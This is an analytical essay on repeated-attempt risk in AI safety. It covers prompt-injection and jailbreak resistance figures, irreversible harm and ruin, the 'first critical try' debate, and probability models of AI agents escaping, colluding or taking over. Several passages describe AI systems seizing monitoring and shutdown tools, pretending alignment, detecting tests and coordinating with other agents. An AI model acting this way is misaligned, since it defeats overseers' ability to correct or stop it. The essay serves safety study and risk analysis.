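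The problem is wider than one company. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, against 65 criteria drawn mainly from established risk management. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. If a limit gives no probability, it also can't specify how many attempts that probability covers. Companies often revise these policies, so the scores apply to the versions assessed.

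Stelling and colleagues point out that such policies are also gaining legal force. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own policy, but it remains unclear what counts as a violation, and words like "severe" won't make that easier to decide.

### Passing at one attempt and failing at a thousand

The system card for Astra does report results by attempt budget in one place. Automated attackers converse with the model, adapting to its answers as they try to get harmful help. For a budget of n attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This is pass@k from the defender's side, because a single successful attack means the model fails. OpenAI notes that the test is particularly demanding for large n. The test leaves out the public product's additional safeguards, so it measures only one layer of protection.

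Elsewhere, the card gives averages per attempt. In indirect prompt injection, attackers hide instructions in a web page or document to redirect the model. The share of these attacks that failed in testing rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. In another test, which OpenAI describes as saturated, users tried to override higher-priority instructions, and Astra resisted 99.99% of the time.

The table shows what these averages would mean for an attacker who makes k independent attempts, each a new attack drawn from the same mix. It illustrates the arithmetic and is not an estimate of the risk to Astra's users.

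| Attempts (k) | All fail at 96.23% per attempt | All fail at 99.79% | All fail at 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 99.8% | 99.99% |
| 10 | 68% | 98% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 2% | 81% | 99% |
| 1,000 | almost 0% | 12% | 90% |
| 10,000 | almost 0% | almost 0% | 37% |

Suppose a company requires its model to resist attack 99% of the time. A model that resists 99.79% of individual attempts passes if the requirement covers one attempt, but falls far short if it must resist all 1,000 attempts in a series. Even the result on the test that OpenAI calls saturated falls below 99% over 1,000 attempts. An attacker who repeats a single attack would usually do worse than the table suggests, because some attacks never work.

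OpenAI also compared the models on more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, where Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Even a behaviour that never appeared in 54,000 independent tasks could have a rate of up to 1 in 18,000, or about 56 times in a million tasks. In an update to the card, OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

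A developer can also try to make later attempts less likely to succeed. OpenAI trained Astra so that it can refuse more requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. If the flag works, someone's thousandth attempt has a lower p than their first, and the table overstates the danger from that person. The flag would help less against someone who spread 1,000 attempts over 1,000 accounts.

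## Does an irreversible success keep the threshold in place?

The third premise of the argument equates risk with the expected number of successes, k times p. This is the right measure when people can repair the damage. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts to defraud a bank, each with a 0.1% chance of success, and each success costs the bank $1 million. The expected loss is $1 million, and it doubles if either k or p doubles. A bank that faces 100 such series a year will lose between $80 million and $120 million in about 95% of years, so it can set money aside and keep operating. This and later calculations in this section use invented numbers and don't estimate any real risk.

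If the first success is irreversible and ends the sequence, the premise fails. There can be at most one success, so the average number of successes equals the chance of a success, which is 63%. Multiplying k by p still gives one, but that product includes attempts that never take place. On average, only 632 of the 1,000 attempts happen, and 632 × 0.1% is 0.63.

The value of a safety measure also depends on whether a success is irreversible. Over 1,000 attempts, halving p from 0.01% to 0.005% halves the expected number of successes and nearly halves the chance of at least one, from 9.5% to 4.9%. Halving p from 1% to 0.5% cuts the expected number of frauds from ten to five, which is worth a lot to a bank, but it lowers the chance of an irreversible success only from 99.996% to 99.3%. Once p is well above 1/k, a moderate improvement in safety does almost nothing to prevent an irreversible success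 unless further improvements follow.

### Successes that people can sometimes undo

Many harms fall between these two cases. If an intruder encrypts a hospital's files, the hospital can restore them as long as its backups work. Let r be the chance that people fully undo a success. Each attempt then causes lasting harm with probability p(1 − r), and the chance of at least one lasting success in k independent attempts is

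1 − (1 − p(1 − r))^k.

The table gives the result for 1,000 attempts.

| Chance that people undo a success (r) | Lasting harm if p = 0.1% | Lasting harm if p = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 99.996% |
| 50% | 39% | 99.3% |
| 90% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 99% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

Undoing 90% of successes has almost the same effect as preventing 90% of the attempts. On a logistic curve, it raises the danger threshold by about 2.3/b, but the risk still rises just as steeply around it. A tenfold increase in p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, then brings the chance of lasting harm back to 63%. Recovery removes the threshold only if it never fails.

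The formula assumes that each recovery succeeds or fails independently of the others. If every recovery depends on the same backup system, and that system has a 10% chance of being useless, the chance of lasting harm with p at 1% is about 10% rather than the 63% the formula gives.

### Ruin under repetition

A small chance of irreversible harm can seem acceptable each time and still make the harm almost certain over many repetitions. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) bases a rule for public policy on this. It uses *ruin* to mean a loss that allows no recovery, as when a gambler loses everything and can't place another bet. In the paper's example, each exposure carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin. Ruin then becomes more likely than not after about 6,900 exposures, and 99% likely after about 46,000.

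Taleb and colleagues conclude that policymakers shouldn't weigh harms against benefits when an action could ruin a whole system. They treat harm that lasts forever as infinite, so any chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. They limit this rule to harm that spreads, so they recommend severe limits on genetically modified crops but not on small amounts of nuclear power, because a nuclear accident would stay local.

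Treating ruin as an infinite harm makes the rule hard to apply, because almost every option, including doing nothing, carries some tiny chance of ruin, and nobody can rank two infinite harms. Taleb and colleagues partly avoid this problem by treating some natural risks as practically zero, since life on Earth has survived trillions of variations over three billion years. But anyone who can check that record lives on a planet where life survived, so they would find a record of survival even if the odds had been poor. Comparing the chance of ruin under each option is more useful.

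The claim that repeated risks always end in ruin also needs a condition. Let pᵢ be the risk on trial i for those who have survived until then. The chance of surviving n trials is

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Each factor 1 − pᵢ is at most e^(−pᵢ), so the product is at most e raised to minus the sum of the risks. If that sum grows without limit, the chance of survival falls to zero. If the sum is finite and no single risk is 100%, there is a positive chance of surviving forever, because from some trial onwards the remaining risks add up to less than one half, and the chance that any of those trials ends in catastrophe can't exceed their sum.

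Risks that shrink towards zero may still be too large to leave any chance of surviving indefinitely. Suppose the risk on trial i is 1/i, starting with the second trial. The chance of surviving through trial n is then 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × (n − 1)/n, which equals 1/n and falls to zero. If the risk is 1/i² instead, the chance of surviving trial i is (i − 1)(i + 1)/i². When these chances are multiplied together, most of the terms cancel, leaving (n + 1)/(2n), which approaches one half.

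| Survival through trial | Risk of 1% each time | Risk of 1/i | Risk of 1/i² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 50% | 75% |
| 10 | 91% | 10% | 55% |
| 100 | 37% | 1% | 50.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.1% | 50.05% |

People usually plan for a limited period. A risk of 1 in 10,000 a year leaves a 99% chance of surviving a century, so Taleb and colleagues go too far when they tell policymakers to treat any genuine risk of ruin as inevitable. Permanent survival is also possible if people keep reducing the risk. If the risk starts at 1% a year and halves every ten years, the yearly risks add up to about 14%, and the chance of surviving forever is about 87%.

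### The dispute over the "first critical try"

In AI safety, the argument from irreversible harm is mostly about *alignment*, which means giving AI systems aims that are safe for people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first to warn about superintelligent AI, argued in 2022 that people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try". He meant the first time anyone runs a system intelligent enough to kill everyone if its aims are wrong. *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky accepts that people can gather information from weaker systems beforehand, but says they can't learn from an error that kills them. He thought that with unlimited retries, they would work out the answer within a hundred years.

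A *critical try* is an occasion when failure by the humans in charge would be irreversible. The developers are the ones trying here, and they fail if an AI system takes over. Developers who face many critical tries have to succeed every time, because an attacker with many attempts needs only one success.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that Yudkowsky often confused the claim that the first critical try has to go right with the claim that people can learn nothing about alignment from experiments and failures before then. Christiano rejected the second claim because he expected people to learn a lot by trial and error. Sam Marks added that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some practice.

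Another critic objected to the word "first". The earliest general-purpose AI systems are too weak to overpower humanity, so developers will have had many tries by the time they build one that can. The critic would call the system that finally ends human control a "last try". This usefully corrects the idea that the first general AI system will be the dangerous one, but Yudkowsky's claim is about the first *critical* try, which can follow any number of harmless ones. A critical try is the last only if it fails because, as Carlsmith points out, developers who succeed may build a more powerful system and face another critical try.

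In May 2026, Yudkowsky answered his critics in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence). He denies ever claiming that experiments are useless, and argues that a project can still be a single try even if people can correct mistakes.

One of his examples is Viking 1, a NASA lander that had worked on Mars for six years. Its engineers could correct its software by radio. In 1982 they sent an update to protect its battery, but the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, and they never regained contact. So r may be high for most failures and zero for a failure that destroys the means of recovery. An AI system that took control of the tools its developers use to monitor and shut it down would also destroy their means of recovery.

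Another example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building in 1929 to stop a German invasion. Their design drew on lessons from the First World War, but in 1940 Germany attacked through the Ardennes forest, where France had expected any advance to be slow. French soldiers fought many battles, but France couldn't replay the war after losing it. A project can therefore have many repeatable parts and still be a single try as a whole. This is a good answer to the claim that gradual progress rules out irreversible failure. But Yudkowsky chose cases that ended badly, so they don't show how often such projects fail.

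### How far the lessons carry over

Both sides accept that people can learn from failures they survive. They disagree about how much of that learning will still apply on a critical try. In a comment on *Irretrievability*, Marks calls this a quantitative disagreement about the value of preparing with weaker systems.

Suppose an AI system has ten flaws, any one of which would be fatal on a critical try. Let t be the chance that work on weaker systems reveals a given flaw in time for developers to fix it. If the flaws are independent, the chance of fixing all ten is t^10, as with the ten-token answers. That chance is 0.1% when t is 50%, 35% when t is 90%, and 90% when t is 99%.

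If t were 90%, Christiano would be right that people can learn a lot from survivable failures, because finding 90% of the flaws instead of 50% makes success over 300 times more likely. Yudkowsky would also be right that the critical try would still probably fail. If there were only one fatal flaw, the same t would give a 90% chance of success.

Yudkowsky expects t to be too low because any safe test differs from a dangerous situation. Lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether they can be trusted with a billion. One of his examples is NASA's Mars Observer probe. Controllers lost contact with it in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit, probably because fuel vapour had leaked and built up during its eleven months in space. Tests on Earth hadn't reproduced those conditions.

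A comment on the post adds that AI systems may be harder to test than rockets, because an AI system may try to work out whether it is being tested. Its aims might also change during long periods of independent work. New models often combine several changes, and competition between companies leaves little time to test those changes together.

Carlsmith points out that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the Moon landing, usually by practising in similar situations where failure does less harm. Developers might also catch an AI system attempting a takeover and learn from that. Another commenter argues from experience in forecasting that people can usually learn something from similar cases, so anyone who claims that one future step will be crucially different needs a specific argument for it.

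The July 2026 incident at OpenAI gives both sides some support. The consequences were survivable, so the company had a chance to learn, but its first repairs didn't stop the agents for long.

Researchers could estimate t for survivable failures by checking how many of a new model's serious problems had already appeared in older ones. But this wouldn't settle the dispute, because a critical try might differ from every earlier test.

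The same long comment suggests two ways to make a critical try safer. Developers can make it less of a first try by testing in conditions very close to real use, which raises t. They can also make it less critical by adding monitoring and other safeguards that catch a failure before it becomes irreversible, which has the same effect as raising r in the earlier formula.

### One success, or several at once

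Carlsmith defines a critical try by what AI systems could do if they tried. He says they have a *decisive strategic advantage* when they could kill or disempower all humans, and he distinguishes four kinds.

| Kind of advantage | What would lead to disaster | Is one success enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent tries to take over | Yes |
| Coordinated | A group of agents agrees to take over together | Yes, if the whole group takes part |
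| Short-term correlated | Many agents seek power within a short period, without coordinating | No, several must go uncorrected together |
| Long-term correlated | Many agents seek power over a long period, without coordinating | No, and people have longer to correct each one |

When an agent has a unilateral advantage, the formula for at least one success applies directly. Carlsmith counts copies of a model as one agent if they work towards the same goal, so a million copies could together have a unilateral advantage. He thinks people should try to ensure that no agent ever gets this advantage, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to stop any single agent.

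People may need other AI systems to stop a powerful agent, for example to defend computer networks against it. If those systems joined the agent, the group might gain an advantage by coordinating. Suppose a takeover would need five agents, each with a 20% chance of being willing to join. All five would be willing about 0.03% of the time if the chances were independent, but 20% of the time if the agents shared the same training and always made the same choice. Adding more agents as guards therefore helps less if they are likely to be unsafe for the same reason. Carlsmith also suggests preventing agents from communicating, though he expects this to be difficult with highly intelligent ones.

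In the correlated cases, no single success is irreversible. Suppose two agents a year escape human control, independently of each other, and disaster requires five at large at once. The average number at large is then twice the number of years it takes to catch one.

| Time to catch an escaped agent | Average number at large | Chance of five or more at a given moment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.17 | 0.0001% |
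| 3 months | 0.5 | 0.02% |
| 6 months | 1 | 0.4% |
| 1 year | 2 | 5% |
| 2 years | 4 | 37% |

Catching agents quickly can therefore prevent disaster even if people can't prevent escapes. But there is still a threshold, and it is steeper than if one escape were enough. If one were enough, the average number of agents at large would have to rise 22-fold, as in the earlier calculations, for the chance of disaster at a given moment to go from 10% to 90%. If disaster requires five agents at large at once, the average only has to rise about 3.3-fold, from 2.4 to 8.0. People can tolerate far more escapes when disaster requires several, but they have less warning once escapes become too frequent.

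The calculation would be too optimistic if something caused many agents to act at once. Carlsmith's examples are a war or natural disaster that weakens human defences, and one agent's visible bid for power that prompts others to join. If a crisis with a 2% chance each year would make enough agents act together to cause a disaster, the annual risk is at least 2%, no matter how quickly people catch individual escapees. He thinks a long-term correlated advantage is easier to prevent than a short-term one, because people have time to deal with one agent before the next acts.

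### When people can no longer resist

People would resist a takeover, which could make the danger threshold so sharp that the number of attempts would hardly matter. The chance that an attempt succeeds, p, might be close to zero while human defences are stronger than the AI systems, and close to one once the AI systems are stronger. If p is one in a billion before that point, 1,000 attempts have only a one-in-a-million chance of producing a success. If p is 99% afterwards, one attempt is almost certainly enough.

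A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose a takeover attempt consists of 1,001 independent clashes, in areas such as computer security, politics and the control of factories, and the AI side has to win most of them.

| AI side's chance in each clash | Takeover in one attempt | Takeover in at least one of 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | about 1 in 12 billion | about 1 in 12 million |
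| 45% | 0.08% | 53% |
| 48% | 10% | almost 100% |
| 50% | 50% | almost 100% |
| 52% | 90% | almost 100% |

With one attempt, the chance of a takeover rises from 10% to 90% as the AI side's chance of winning each clash rises from 48% to 52%. Luck mostly evens out over many clashes, so a slight advantage in each one makes a takeover very likely. With a thousand attempts, the chance per clash at which a takeover becomes as likely as not falls only from 50% to about 45%.

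This result depends on the clashes being independent. Suppose each attempt involves some luck that affects every clash at once, such as a flaw in widely used software or a political crisis. If this luck follows a bell curve and typically raises or lowers the AI side's chance in all the clashes by about ten percentage points, 1,000 attempts lower the midpoint from 50% to about 18%. An AI side that would usually lose badly could then win by trying until it got lucky.

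The budget therefore matters a lot if luck differs greatly between attempts, but hardly at all if attempts of the same strength nearly always end the same way. Past wars suggest that shared luck can be important, as when Germany's route through the Ardennes undermined France's entire defensive plan. But it is unclear how often an AI system could try again after failing, and the system in the example needs hundreds of attempts to benefit fully from luck.

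The threshold also depends on human defences, which can improve along with AI. If defences improve at the same rate as the systems they guard against, p can stay low even as AI capability rises. A sudden advance on one side could still shift the balance enough to cross a narrow threshold.

### A critical period without one critical try

Carlsmith notes that there may be no specific point at which an AI system gains a decisive advantage. A series of systems might each be more likely than the last to succeed in a takeover if it tried. On a logistic curve with steepness b, the chance of success p rises from 1% to 99% as capability increases by 9.2/b. If each new model adds much less than that, several models will have an intermediate chance of success.

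Larger steps between models could skip this range, as the step from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra may have done on AISI's Zero Energy network. But that was one task, and a takeover would require success at many.

Suppose six models in a row have chances of 1%, 3%, 5%, 5%, 3% and 1% of causing an irreversible takeover, with the risk rising as capability grows and then falling as safeguards improve. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one model causes a takeover is 17%. This would be a *critical period*, in which the danger is spread across the series rather than concentrated in one model.

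Marks similarly describes a future with some probability of irreversible catastrophe at each level of capability. The long comment on *Irretrievability* also predicts several critical tries, and gives an example in which each has a one-in-three chance of failing. If the tries are independent, two of them give a 56% chance of at least one failure. The one-in-three figure is a rough judgement, so the example is more reliable as an illustration of how risk can accumulate than as an estimate of its size.

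The tries may not be independent. Carlsmith points out that uncertainty can be about an underlying fact, such as whether ordinary training makes AI systems pretend to be aligned so that they can gain power later. With ten critical tries that each have an independent 10% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 65%. But if there is a 10% chance that ordinary training always produces dangerous systems and a 90% chance that it never does, the overall chance of failure stays at 10%. Surviving the first try would then show that ordinary training doesn't produce dangerous systems. If the danger appears only in more capable models, surviving an early try is weaker evidence.

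Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes an *accumulative* view of AI catastrophe. On this view, smaller harms from AI, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and economic disruption, gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse. No decisive act by an AI system is needed. Kasirzadeh contrasts this with the more common *decisive* view, which Ord expressed when he described an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event.

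Suppose that society has a 99% chance of recovering from the first major disruption, and that each disruption doubles the chance of failing to recover from the next. Society would have an 18% chance of getting through seven disruptions, compared with 93% if the chance of recovery stayed at 99%. The seventh disruption would be the most likely to cause a collapse, even if it were no larger than the first. There would still be a threshold, but it would depend on society's resilience as well as on AI capability.

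Taleb and colleagues give a reason to doubt that small harms always build up in this way. A coffee cup on a table can survive millions of small earthquakes without getting weaker, though one large earthquake would break it. Things that last usually withstand or repair minor damage. The accumulative view is therefore more plausible if disruptions arrive faster than society can recover from them. If society recovers fully each time, the disruptions remain separate risks.

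Commenters also disagree about how long a critical period lasts. Marks expects the danger to recur for a limited number of rounds, until a catastrophe happens or people hand over to AI systems that can handle later risks properly. Another commenter replies that those systems would keep building successors, which would all have to remain safe. If the risk starts at 10% and halves with each generation, the chance that no generation ever fails is about 81%. If the risk instead falls to 1% per generation and stays there, the chance of getting through 100 generations is about 37%, and if the generations never end, an eventual failure is certain.
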